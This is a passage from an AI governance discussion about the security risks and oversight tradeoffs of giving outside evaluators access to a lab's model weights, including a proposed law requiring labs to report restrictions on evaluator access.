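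The added security risk depends on what outsiders receive. Suppose five institutions each give ten people access to copies of the example lab's weights. At the 0.2% yearly risk per person used earlier, the chance of a theft or leak would rise from 10% to 18%. If those 50 people used the model only on the lab's own computers, there would be no outside copies to steal, although someone could still misuse their accounts.

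Most evaluators should therefore work on the lab's computers, as the METR team at Anthropic does on company laptops. However, the lab can then record what they read and may be able to tell which employees they talk to. A separate copy of the weights in a government institute would be harder for a lab's leader to control, but it is worth the risk only if the institute can guard the weights at least as well as the lab can.

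A leader can also switch off an outside evaluator's access if it runs through the lab's computers. A law could require the lab to tell a regulator within a day of restricting an evaluator's access, and could let the evaluator report the restriction independently in case nobody at the lab does.
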